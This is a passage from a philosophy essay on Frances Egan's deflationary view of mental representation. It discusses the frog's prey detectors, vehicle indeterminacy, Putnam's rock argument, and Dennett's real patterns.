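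In one dimension and without the smoothing, the second step adds the values of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. If a row of intensities reads 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, the results for the four inner points are 0, 10, −10 and 0. The sign changes at the edge between dark and light. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, describes cells in the retina that do something similar. Light in the centre of a cell's patch excites the cell, and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it. The two effects cancel when the whole patch is bright, but not when an edge falls across it.

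So far the description mentions only numbers and light. It doesn't explain why this computation helps anyone to see, and in some environments it wouldn't help. Egan therefore adds what she calls the *ecological component*, general facts about the organism's normal surroundings, including which outside conditions reliably accompany which internal states. In our surroundings, sharp changes in intensity usually come from the boundaries of objects or from changes in surface or lighting. The *theory proper* consists of the function computed, the structures and processes that compute it, and the ecological component.

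Egan argues that the theory proper is enough to explain both success and failure. For the frog, it would describe how small dark moving objects drive the fibres and how the firing leads to a snap, and it would include the fact that most such objects near a pond are edible. This explains why frogs get enough to eat and why a frog snaps at a lead pellet and gets no food from it, without any mention of what the firing represents.

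### What the gloss is for

When researchers say that a structure in the visual system represents an *edge*, or that the frog's fibre represents a *fly*, they assign what Egan calls *cognitive content*. She regards this as a *gloss*, an informal characterization that accompanies the theory. Vision research starts from questions about how people see what is where, and these questions are already about representing the world. Calling a structure a representation of an edge shows how a theory about light intensities answers them. The gloss also helps researchers track information through many stages of processing. Before anyone has described a mechanism, a label such as "edge" can stand in for it. Egan adds in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a gloss lets theorists divide a mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes.

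The philosopher William Bechtel objects that Egan's view misdescribes neuroscience. His example is the place cells in the rat's hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. He thinks research on these cells aims to find out what they represent, so content is more than a commentary on the results. Egan replies that the achievement was to discover where the rat has to be for a cell to fire and how the firing affects what the rat does next. Once researchers know that, she thinks, saying that the cell represents the location is convenient but adds nothing to the theory. On this view, most of what the first experimenters learned about the frog's fibres also belongs to the theory, and the gloss adds only the claim that the fibres represent what they fire for.

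A reader of the precis raised a different worry, that interests enter the theory as well. Someone who calls part of a frog a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted it and chosen which of its many correlations to study. Egan answers that we can use representational terms to pose the question without needing them in the explanation. She also grants that relevance is partly pragmatic. This seems harmless as long as interests only determine which causal facts we look for, since the facts don't change with the question.

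### Why the frog's signal needs a theorist

Egan's argument for treating cognitive content as a gloss starts from correlations, which she regards as objective. Nobody could correctly interpret a frog's signal as representing the Dow Jones index, whatever they wanted to explain, because share prices have no causal connection with the signal. But too many candidates for the signal's content do have such a connection.

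Egan thinks that none of the natural relations philosophers have proposed narrows a state's candidate contents to one. If a brain state represents whatever causes it, a cat and the cat-like pattern on the retina can both cause the same state, so it could represent either. Theories that appeal to biological function leave it disputed whether a frog's state represents *fly*, *frog food* or *small dark moving thing*. Others appeal to structural similarity, the relation between a map and its territory, but one set of internal states is likely to share its structure with many external things. A philosopher could add conditions until only one candidate remained, but Egan suspects the resulting relation would be so elaborate that we would wonder why it should determine content.

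Egan thinks that "explanatory focus resolves indeterminacy". The theorist's goal settles which label to use, which these relations can't do, so explaining the frog's niche calls for one label and explaining its eyes for another. She points out that *fly* emphasises what normally causes the firing, while *frog food* emphasises the nourishment that follows from it. The theorists are describing different parts of one causal chain.

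Egan can favour *fly* over *momentary stage of a fly* without needing a biological question, because theorists write in a public language that divides the world into flies, not fly stages. This is a rather weak reason for preferring one content to the other, but the choice matters little because the same firings are accurate under both.

Whether a firing at a pellet is a mistake therefore depends on which label the theorist has assigned. Egan holds that states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, so without a gloss the signal has causes and effects but is neither right nor wrong. This sounds odd for frogs that lived before there were biologists, but Egan could say that a present-day theorist can apply a gloss to them, much as a historian can give a Viking ship's longitude from Greenwich. She would have to add, however, that nothing about the frogs themselves made *fly* the correct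 gloss.

### The comparison with temperature

In the 2025 book, Egan compares assigning content with measuring temperature. As Orlandi explains in a review, someone who says that an object is at 20°C is using a number to pick out a physical state, not crediting the object with a numerical property. Only some facts about the numbers carry over to the state. For instance, 40 is twice 20, but an object at 40°C is not twice as hot as one at 20°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 104 and 68. But the rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 20°C on both scales. Egan thinks a sentence such as "it is raining" can likewise pick out a state of someone who believes that it is raining, even if nothing in the person's head is like a sentence.

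She also applies the comparison to a well-known thought experiment. Oscar lives on Earth, and a physically identical twin lives on a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemistry. Many philosophers say that Oscar thinks about water and the twin thinks about the other liquid. Egan suggests that the two contents pick out the same internal state, as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers stand for one property, the boiling point of water, whereas the two contents are about different liquids. Orlandi has a related doubt, because choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary in a way that choosing which belief to ascribe to someone is not, and it is unclear what would correspond to a change of scale.

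The frog case raises the same difficulty. A formula converts every Celsius reading into a Fahrenheit one, so a thermometer that is wrong on one scale is wrong on the other. No such formula converts *fly* into *small dark moving thing*, because the pellet makes the first label inaccurate and the second accurate. The comparison with temperature scales works well for the toy cells, where "A and B differ" and "C is 1" always agree, but only partly for the frog. Both labels can pick out the same state of the optic nerve, as two numbers pick out one temperature, but they give that state different correctness conditions, and content is supposed to settle what those conditions are.

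### Does the signal have a content anyway?

Several philosophers commented on Egan's book on the *Brains* blog in 2026, and Aizawa (2025), in *CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, announced a symposium in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* for the last quarter of that year, with invited commentaries from Mark Sprevak, Zoe Drayson and others.

Orlandi objects that uncertainty about a toad's neurons doesn't show that they lack content. Orlandi also argues that some attributions of content are better than others, depending on how the mechanism works and on the system and environment it works in. Orlandi compares the mechanism to an aneroid barometer, which responds to air pressure and can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where.

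Egan can accept most of this, since she also thinks that mechanism and environment rule out many contents. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she says she disagrees with realists about whether such facts determine content completely or need help from the theorist's goals. The barometer example doesn't settle that, because it already includes people's purposes. The barometer is an altimeter in a cockpit because people calibrated it in feet and pilots read it that way. To use the example against Egan, a realist needs something in the frog or its history that determines content as the pilot's use does for the barometer. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea defends his own candidate against Egan.

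Orlandi credits a similar objection to William Ramsey. In *Defending Representation Realism* (2021), Ramsey also argues that positions like Egan's are unstable, because they either fail to describe what scientists do or turn into realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no mental representations. Ramsey requires, among other things, that a theory not explain representation away by reducing it to a mere chain of causes. Egan rejects this requirement because she thinks any successful reduction will seem to have lost what it explains. For example, biochemistry explained life without a vital force, and nobody now concludes that it left life out.

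The comparison helps Egan only if there is nothing left for content to explain. A realist about content can also give up some precision. According to Heemskerk, Ramsey thinks we should expect and tolerate some indeterminacy. If so, the frog's signal might have a content that is too coarse to distinguish *fly* from *frog food* but exists whether or not anyone has a theory about it.

### Is the mathematics any more determinate?

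Egan keeps cognitive content out of the theory proper partly because it is indeterminate. Facchin argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that mathematical content has the same problem. We could interpret the states of an adder with inputs from 1 to 9 as US presidents instead of numbers. Instead of computing 7 + 9 = 16, it would then compute a function that takes Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, to Lincoln, the sixteenth. The vehicles and their causal relations are the same under both interpretations.

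Facchin's other examples don't need such a silly interpretation. Suppose a device has two states, @ and #, and outputs @ when both inputs are @ and # otherwise. It computes AND if @ means *true* and OR if @ means *false*. A simpler device, which turns @ into # and # into @, computes NOT on either reading, so we can know which function it computes without knowing which state means *true*. Similarly, the voltage machine still adds if we double every number in its interpretation, since 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 6 = 10.

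Egan replies to Facchin in the book. Shagrir reports in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that Egan dismisses deviant interpretations because they don't help to explain anything. In her view, mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organization behind a capacity, and interpretations involving presidents don't help with that. Shagrir thinks this reply doesn't deal with AND and OR, because each can be the useful interpretation of the same device.

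A gate whose output voltage is low only when both inputs are low can be installed in two robots. In the first, a touch on the left or right of the hand sends a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. The arm moves when something touches either side, so OR explains it. In the second, a touch sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. The arm now moves only when something touches both sides, so AND explains it. Shagrir holds that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan explains that this matters for her view because, if content is a gloss, Shagrir's claim would make the computational description partly a gloss too.

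But the robots also differ in their wiring, a causal fact that Egan can put in the theory proper. Shagrir anticipates this kind of answer and says that the indeterminacy can extend to the whole system. That extension looks less serious, because the two descriptions of the whole system are equivalent. "The arm moves if something touches the left or the right" and "the arm stays still if nothing touches the left and nothing touches the right" state the same fact about the first robot, one with OR and the other with AND, so choosing between them is like choosing a coordinate system.

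Egan seems willing to treat mathematical content in this relaxed way. She writes that there is little point in asking whether a structure *really* represents a particular vector, because that description is justified if it captures the causal organization. This protects her view from most of Facchin's examples, but it reduces the contrast between the two kinds of content. The causal pattern belongs firmly in the theory, and the numbers are a good way of writing it down. Orlandi wonders whether "mathematical content" deserves to be called content at all.

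Michael Kirchhoff concludes in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that we shouldn't be realists about computational vehicles either, because computational models are idealized. Egan defends the opposite view in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*. She had already pointed out in *Explaining representation* (2013) that even hand calculators are noisy and that every physical system computes a function only under idealization.

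### Do some explanations need cognitive content?

Matthen thinks Egan's theory proper leaves out something psychologists want to explain. The visual system produces the same state, call it C, for a sphere and for a cleverly lit flat surface. People in state C cup their hands to pick the thing up, and they expect it to roll on a slope. Matthen takes these responses to show that people treat C as the sign of a sphere, since they know that spheres roll but have no beliefs about "C-objects". If the link between C and spheres is innate, he argues, it is part of the visual system and not a commentator's addition. He considers the boundary around the "theory proper" artificial.

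Egan replies that her theory already includes the environment and the organism's use of the mechanism. She denies only that cognitive content is essential to the mechanism, since the same mechanism might get a different content in other surroundings. She also suspects that Matthen is relying on conscious experience. A person's experience of a sphere may well have content, but it doesn't follow that every unconscious state behind it has content essentially. This seems right, but Matthen has still found a fact about the perceiver, the cupped hands, that favours *sphere* over *sphere or clever lighting* without reference to a theorist, even if Egan can describe it in causal terms.

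Egan counts content as part of a theory only if scientists use it to tell states apart and some natural relation fixes it. Heemskerk argues that content in a 2017 study of monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both conditions. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the height of the eyes) and 25 for its appearance (such as the texture of the skin). They found that a cell in the face areas has its own weight for each number, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results (a dot product). Some cells give most of their weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that the two kinds of cell compute the same function and differ only in content.

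That conclusion depends on how finely we distinguish functions. Suppose a face is described by just two numbers, 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with weights (1, 0) outputs 3 and a cell with weights (0, 1) outputs 5. Both cells compute a dot product, but their outputs differ for the same face, so in an ordinary sense they compute different functions. Heemskerk considers this reply and says that no mathematical principle determines the weights. They come from the cells' responses to features of faces in the outside world, and without those features we couldn't explain how the monkey recognises anyone.

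Egan can agree with that as well, because she puts the relation between a cell and the outside feature that drives it inside the theory proper. Heemskerk objects that her ecological component is too loose, since faces often appear with hands, which have nothing to do with recognising faces. But Chang and Tsao varied shape and appearance independently on artificial faces, so they learned what the cells respond to, not just what tends to be nearby. The study shows that the theory needs these causal facts, but not obviously that it also needs conditions under which a cell's firing is *mistaken*. Heemskerk even allows that calling these cells representations of *faces* is a gloss, since Chang and Tsao defined shape and appearance exactly but didn't define a face.

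Facchin's second objection also concerns mistakes. Egan explains some failed reaches as arithmetic errors. If a hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 3), the hand has to move by the difference, (3, 2). If the motor system computes (4, 2) instead, the hand overshoots. Facchin points out that an arithmetic error explains a failed reach only if the numbers stand for positions or distances, since miscalculating the square root of 75 would not make anyone miss a cup.

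Facchin also discusses artificial networks that classify pictures. Changing as little as one pixel can make such a network misclassify a picture with high confidence. This surprised researchers, even though they knew the mathematical function that these networks compute. A known function can have consequences that nobody has worked out, so the surprise doesn't prove that the mathematics is incomplete. But to count an output as an error, we have to add to the function what the picture shows and what the network is for. Egan would call this addition a gloss, and Facchin thinks the explanation needs it.

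### Ordinary thoughts

Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, is not troubled by the claim that science can do without content. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished the *scientific image* of the world from the *manifest image*, in which people have thoughts and reasons. Chirimuuta argues that scientific explanation is limited to causes from the outset. The absence of representing relations from scientific theories is therefore not a discovery that there are none, and it doesn't discredit the ordinary idea that people think about things. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that nobody has to choose between the images. She rejects only a philosophical mixture of the two, in which a scientific theory must describe the mind as representing things.

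Chirimuuta's point also applies to the frog. If theories of causes leave out content by design, then Egan's claim that the theory proper leaves out content is no reason to think that the frog's signal has none. The argument that the signal has no fixed content has to rest on there being more than one candidate for what it represents.

Egan also extends her view to beliefs, which raises the regress from the end of the previous section. If the theorist's own goal has content only relative to a gloss, it is hard to see how that goal could make the content of the frog's signal determinate. Egan could answer that the goal is a real state of the theorist, and that it causes the theorist to write "fly" whatever content anyone assigns to the goal. That answer stops the regress of causes but doesn't explain why writing "fly" amounts to choosing *fly* rather than *frog food*. Egan allows that people's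 thoughts may have an intentionality of their own, but she calls it mysterious and treats it as something for science to explain.

### Which steps Egan accepts

Egan accepts step (1) of the numbered argument, that labels depend on the analyst's variables. She accepts step (2) only for the choice among candidates that the correlations leave open. Her answer to step (3), which equates content with what the correct label states, depends on the kind of label. She calls the variables in an experiment "objective determinants of content, not content itself", so "pure for C" describes what drives a cell but does not give it a content. A label such as *fly* does state a content, but only within a gloss. With these limits she can accept step (4), that nothing apart from interests fixes *one* content. She rejects step (5), because a theorist with a goal can say whether the pellet fooled the frog. But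 she has no determinate answer for someone who insists that the frog was either mistaken or not regardless of anyone's goals.

Experimenters who study different variables give the same cell different labels, as Egan's view predicts. Realists predict this too, so it is hardly evidence for her view. Even if evolution had given every cell exactly one content, researchers with different questions would still describe the same cell differently. The results from Dang's group are even weaker evidence, because no cell got a new correctness condition when the share of mixed cells changed.

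Cases like the frog's are better evidence because the labels conflict over which firings are mistakes, and agreement about the causal facts has not ended the dispute. How biologists handle such conflicts also matters, since Egan wants her account to fit scientific practice. It would count against her account if researchers who disagreed over *fly* and *small dark moving thing* designed an experiment to find out which was right and accepted the result whatever their goals. It would count in its favour if they kept both labels and used each for a different question.

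## Whether the representing states themselves depend on the analyst

Egan can let content vary with a theorist's purpose because she thinks the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content, stays fixed. A biologist who relabels the frog's burst from *fly* to *small dark moving thing* is still talking about the same burst in the same optic nerve. But biologists also have to decide which fibres and how many milliseconds to include in the burst, and whether the exact timing of the impulses matters. If the right answers depend on the analyst's interests, then so does the vehicle.

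### Finding the same pattern again

Scientists tend to believe that something is real if they can find it at different times, in different laboratories and with different instruments, since the quirks of one instrument are unlikely to show up in another. Mace points out in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that this test requires a way to tell when two patterns of activity are the same. No two recordings agree in every detail, so someone has to decide which details matter. Two bursts that each contain ten impulses in a tenth of a second match if only the firing rate matters, but they may not match if the timing of each impulse matters.

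One of Mace's cases is the *engram*, the trace that learning leaves in the brain and that an animal uses to remember. Researchers can genetically modify animals so that active neurons produce a green fluorescent protein. The cells that glow after an animal learns something are a candidate for the engram.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cells in some region are active after a mouse learns that a box is dangerous. The next day the mouse returns to the box and 100 cells are active, but only 30 of them were active the day before. (Chance alone would give an overlap of about 10.) If the engram is a particular set of cells, most of it did not come back, or perhaps the engram was only ever those 30 cells. If it is a level of activity, one cell in ten, it came back exactly. The second measure also works across animals, which have no cells in common. But it would count any 100 active cells in the region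 as the same engram, including those that are active in a safe box.

Measuring the percentage of active cells is an example of *coarse-graining*, which means treating patterns as the same despite some differences between them. Neuroscientists also do this when they smooth a train of impulses or average over a group of animals. Mace considers it good scientific practice but doubts it shows that the brain itself uses the resulting patterns.

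Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, adds that researchers don't agree on what kind of thing an engram is. It might be a group of cells, the synapses that connect them, or molecules such as RNA. Researchers have trouble telling which by interfering with the brain, because doing so changes several things at once. Stimulating the glowing cells also drives their synapses and alters their chemistry, so if the mouse then behaves as though it remembers the box, any of the three could be responsible.

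Mace describes these problems as gaps in our knowledge, so they leave the vehicle underdetermined, but there may still be a fact about what it is. Mace thinks the gaps are unusually hard to close because the normal remedy is to compare results from different methods, and that comparison already needs a measure of sameness. This is a good reason to be careful about claiming to have found an engram, but not a reason to think that the engram depends on the people looking for it.

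An obvious place to look for the missing fact is in how later areas of the brain respond to neural activity. In an exchange with a reader, Mace says that a neural representation has properties to which a later area is sensitive. The exact timing of impulses matters if that area reacts only to impulses that arrive together, but not if it simply adds them up over a tenth of a second. Two later areas might react to different properties of the same activity, which would then contain two vehicles. Which of these is true doesn't depend on researchers' interests, even if they don't know the answer.

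### Do researchers need content to find a vehicle?

Mace and Roskies argue that content enters earlier, while experimenters are still looking for the vehicle. As experimenters revise the variable they provisionally treat as the content, they may also change the candidate vehicle, from firing rates to timing or from single cells to a whole population. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan cannot both be a realist about vehicles and keep content out of the theory, since researchers need content to identify the vehicles. They grant that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms, but they think separating that theory from the work that produced it is only a verbal manoeuvre.

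Egan replies that the variables that help to determine content belong in the theory, but content itself does not. She also distinguishes between how researchers find something and what they find. The idea that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges might help researchers to locate the cells and work out exactly what drives them, but it doesn't follow that representing edges is an essential property of the cells. Egan adds that a theory should also hold in surroundings where the original label would not apply.

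This is a good answer to the argument from discovery. Astronomers found Neptune because Uranus strayed from its predicted path, but the predictions aren't part of Neptune. Experimenters can also find all of their correlations without asking which firings are mistakes, so the correlations alone don't supply a correctness condition.

It is less clear that Egan can set aside the experimenters' choice of variables. In the toy example with variables A, B and C, an experimenter who looks only for A will find cell 2 but overlook cell 1, whose average rate is the same for both values of A. One who looks only for C will find cell 1 but overlook cell 2, and one who looks for a single cell that responds to B will find neither, although the two cells together carry B. What experimenters identify as "the vehicle" therefore depends on which variable they look for, even if they never mention content. Still,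 the cells and their rates are the same whichever variable they choose, and each experimenter could accept what the others found.

Shagrir points out that we also choose how to group physical states into vehicles. Imagine a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If we count medium and high as 1 and low as 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device computes OR. If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. The two descriptions have different vehicles, whereas in the earlier gate only the interpretation of the vehicles changed.

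*Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* gives a general answer to such cases. Once we have specified how a device behaves at different voltages, Egan sees no indeterminacy left for content to resolve. For the three-level device, both two-level descriptions follow from the full table, so we don't need to choose between them. If the output drives a motor that starts only at the high voltage, that causal fact about the motor gives us a reason to group medium with low.

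### Vehicles without separate parts

The toy cells were separate units, but Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, argues that mixed selectivity often makes it impossible to assign one content to one cell, or to any separate group of cells. The main example is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues. Monkeys watched a field of moving red and green dots. On some trials a cue told them to look left or right according to the direction most dots were moving, and on others according to the more common colour. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice.

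The team therefore looked at the whole population in its *state space*, which has one axis for each cell's firing rate, like the graph of the two toy cells. The population's activity at any moment is a point in this space, and over a trial the point traces a path. They first reduced the space to the 12 dimensions that captured most of the variation, using a method that takes no information about the task. Then they looked for the directions within those dimensions that best matched motion, colour, cue and choice. Both motion and colour moved the point on every trial, but only motion moved it along the choice direction on motion trials, and only colour did on colour trials.

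The following made-up rates show how a population can keep two variables apart when no cell does. Let m be the strength of the motion and c the predominance of red, and suppose that two cells fire at these rates:

r₁ = 10 + 3m + c

r₂ = 10 + m + 3c

Both cells respond to both motion and colour. If m rises by 1, the point moves 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If c rises by 1, it moves 1 along the first and 3 along the second. So motion and colour move the point in different directions, although neither has a cell of its own.

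Burnston bases his version of vehicle realism on this idea. A system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has "distinct effects on the dynamics of the system" and those effects lead the system to fulfil a *task function*. This is Shea's term for an outcome that a system produces robustly and that selection, learning, survival or design has stabilized. The vehicles can overlap completely in space.

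Burnston uses this against Shea, who divides the same population into one vehicle for the cue and a two-dimensional vehicle for motion and colour. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count two input vehicles instead, or a single three-dimensional one, and thinks nothing in the population makes one count better than the others. If that is right, the number of vehicles depends partly on the analyst, though the path through the state space does not.

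Mante's team used their own task variables to choose which directions to look for, so the representing states may still seem to depend on the experimenters' choices. In the two-cell example, we could replace m and c with u = m + c and v = m − c. Raising u by 1 while v stays fixed moves the point by (2, 2), and raising v by 1 while u stays fixed moves it by (1, −1). Since these effects are also distinct, the first half of Burnston's definition doesn't favour motion and colour over their sum and difference.

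The second half is stronger because of how the monkeys learned the task. On motion trials the correct choice depended on m, and changing c alone made no difference. Changing either u or v alone changes m, so neither is irrelevant on any kind of trial. Only the description in terms of m and c separates what the monkeys had to use from what they had to ignore. The experimenters chose those variables, but they then trained the monkeys on them, so their choice became part of the causal history of the monkeys' brains, and reanalysing the data with u and v does not change that history.

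Mante's team also trained an artificial network on the task and gave it brief pulses of motion or colour. On colour trials, the network's state returned to where it had been after a motion pulse, but a colour pulse left it at a new point on the way to a choice. The network's later activity differs in this way whichever variables we use to describe the pulses. Outside the laboratory, however, nobody has set the animal a task, so Burnston needs evolution or the animal's own learning to supply one.

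The variables in an analysis can also determine whether a group of cells looks like a separate vehicle. In a 2015 study that Burnston discusses, Laurence Hunt and colleagues recorded from monkeys choosing between rewards with different drawbacks, such as a delay. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to represent the value of the chosen option, as though they carried out a late stage in a calculation. But activity across the whole population also rose faster on high-value trials. When the team added a measure of this speed to their equations, chosen value explained nothing further about the cells' responses. They concluded that the apparent signal was a by-product of how quickly the population moved towards a choice. A regression cannot by itself prove which of two correlated quantities matters to the rest of the brain, but the answer to that question does not depend on the researchers'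 interests.

### Can a rock compute anything?

A more radical argument starts from the freedom to group physical states. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

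A rock can be described as going through the same sequence of states as a machine that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ stand for all the states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on up to s₇. If a is defined as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any other sequence of states. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program.

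If this were enough for computing, Egan's realization function would be far too easy to satisfy, and any object would contain whatever vehicles we liked. Chalmers answers that a machine's rules also cover what did not happen. They determine which state follows A however the machine came to be in A, and which state would follow one it never entered. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state on neither of Putnam's lists. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that these lists are unnatural, because that objection needs an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and there seems to be none.

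The reply needs strengthening. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through the same sequence whatever the surroundings, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial provides spare states for the parts of the machine that a given run never reaches. Chalmers shows that any object with both implements every automaton that has no inputs. He concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

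Adding inputs helps, because the object must then be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never received. But under the same definition, a device that always outputs 0, for example, implements a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs 0 either way, as long as the device has a dial and a record of its past inputs. Chalmers therefore requires the states to have separate parts, in different physical regions, that affect one another as the program specifies. One could still in principle contrive a system that meets this requirement without really running the program, but such a system with three parts would have to triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

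In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers credits Tim Maudlin with a related worry, that blocking a connection a brain isn't using could hardly change the person's experience. This may be a problem for computational theories of consciousness, but it seems less serious for representation. A driver learns nothing from a fuel gauge stuck at "half full", even when the tank happens to be half full, because the gauge would read the same at any other level.

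Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation can probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but he still thinks computation is observer-relative. Chalmers agrees only in the weak sense that one system can implement several automata and observers can choose which to describe. He holds that whether the system implements a particular automaton is an objective matter. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, similarly hold that a system's dynamics usually do not determine which function it computes. The causal reply therefore rules out Putnam's arbitrary groupings but leaves more than one legitimate grouping, as with the three-level device.

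### If vehicles are relative too

Mace and Roskies suspect that the best response is pragmatism about both vehicles and contents, and they cite the philosopher Rosa Cao as an example. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, lists several notions of representation, one of which is a pattern of neural activity that researchers identify by how it varies with "variables of interest". A pragmatist can say that such a pattern is a representation if researchers can find it again with some probe and if altering it has the effects they would expect from its supposed role. A different probe might pick out different representations, and neither set would have to be the true one. Some patterns would still fail the requirement about alteration, since rearranging the molecules in Searle's wall would not edit a document.

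This kind of pragmatism creates a dilemma for anyone who argues from relative labels to indeterminate content. If having to choose a grouping makes vehicles interest-relative, then much of science should be interest-relative too, since physicists ignore the differences between individual molecules when they measure temperature, and biologists ignore the differences between individual frogs. Neuroscience would be interest-relative at every level, and content would have no special problem. If choosing a grouping is harmless because causal facts determine whether the grouping works, then choosing variables is harmless too, and the mere fact that analysts choose them doesn't support step (2), the claim that only their interests make one choice correct.

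To escape the dilemma, Egan needs a difference between vehicles and contents that doesn't come from the analyst's choices, and the frog example provides one. The two-level and three-level descriptions of the same device can both be true. But the contents *fly* and *small dark moving thing* imply different answers to whether the lead pellet fooled the frog, and nothing about vehicles alone produces a conflict of that kind. Experiments can sometimes resolve the conflict. Mace notes that if researchers found cells in a toad's retina that responded to flies but not to small moving black dots, they could rule out the dots, but the frog's fibres respond to both.

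## Dennett's real patterns and rival descriptions of the same data

Flies and small dark moving things both set off the frog's prey detectors, so each label describes something the fibres really do. By Daniel Dennett's test, a description picks up something real if it makes the data shorter to describe. Whether it passes doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But several rival descriptions of the same data can pass, and Dennett thinks that in some of these cases no fact decides between them.

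### Six frames of dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, introduces the test with six pictures, or frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, starting with black, to make five black bars. Random noise turned some of the dots the wrong colour. Dennett calls the pattern of bars *bar code*. It is almost perfect in frame D. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F has so much that nobody could tell it from random dots.

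A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so sending someone a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. This full listing is the *bit map*. We could instead describe the bar code pattern and then list the dots that depart from it. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than a full listing can specify it.

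The length of such a description has two parts:

total length = length of the pattern + length of the error list

A frame with 1% noise has 9 wrong dots. Saying where each one is takes about 10 bits, or 90 in all, and a more efficient code brings this down to about 73. At 10% noise we need the better code, because a plain list of 90 positions would already take 900 bits. If the errors are random and a proportion p of the dots are wrong, the best code needs about

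900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that the pattern itself takes 50 bits to describe.

| Wrong dots | Error list (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 |

With a quarter of the dots wrong, the pattern still saves 120 bits. With half of them wrong, it saves nothing, and describing it adds 50 bits. A pattern that takes 50 bits to describe breaks even at about 36% noise. That figure follows from the size of the frame and the length of the pattern's description, not from anyone's choice.

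A pattern can exist even if we can't see it. Dennett points out that if we rewrote a noisy frame as a string of hexadecimal digits (a notation with sixteen symbols), we would probably notice no regularity in it. Creatures with other senses might see patterns that we miss.

But brevity doesn't always pick out one pattern. Suppose someone finds a more complicated pattern in the frame with 10% noise. It takes 399 bits to describe but gets only 1% of the dots wrong, and correcting those errors takes another 73 bits, for a total of 472. The simple pattern also comes to 472 bits, 50 for the pattern and 422 for its errors. Both descriptions are little more than half as long as the bit map, so both pass Dennett's test, which compares each description only with the bit map. Both would still pass if one were slightly shorter than the other.

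Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, separates the objective part of Dennett's account from the pragmatic part. How far a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact. Which compression someone should use also depends on how much detail they can do without, how accurate their predictions have to be and how much calculation it requires.

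### Two people betting on the same data

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bar code pattern and allows for a high rate of errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors, perhaps 5%, but has to work much harder to calculate each bet. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that an illusion wouldn't make anyone rich, and that the simpler system leaves time for more bets. Dennett sees no need to call either of them wrong.

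This case is fairly easy to accept because Brown's pattern contains Jones's and adds to it, but beliefs are harder. Dennett thinks that we attribute beliefs and desires to people, or take the *intentional stance* towards them, because this lets us predict their behavior with very little effort. We can predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them, and we don't have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from there to the muscles. For Dennett, beliefs are real patterns in what people do and are disposed to do.

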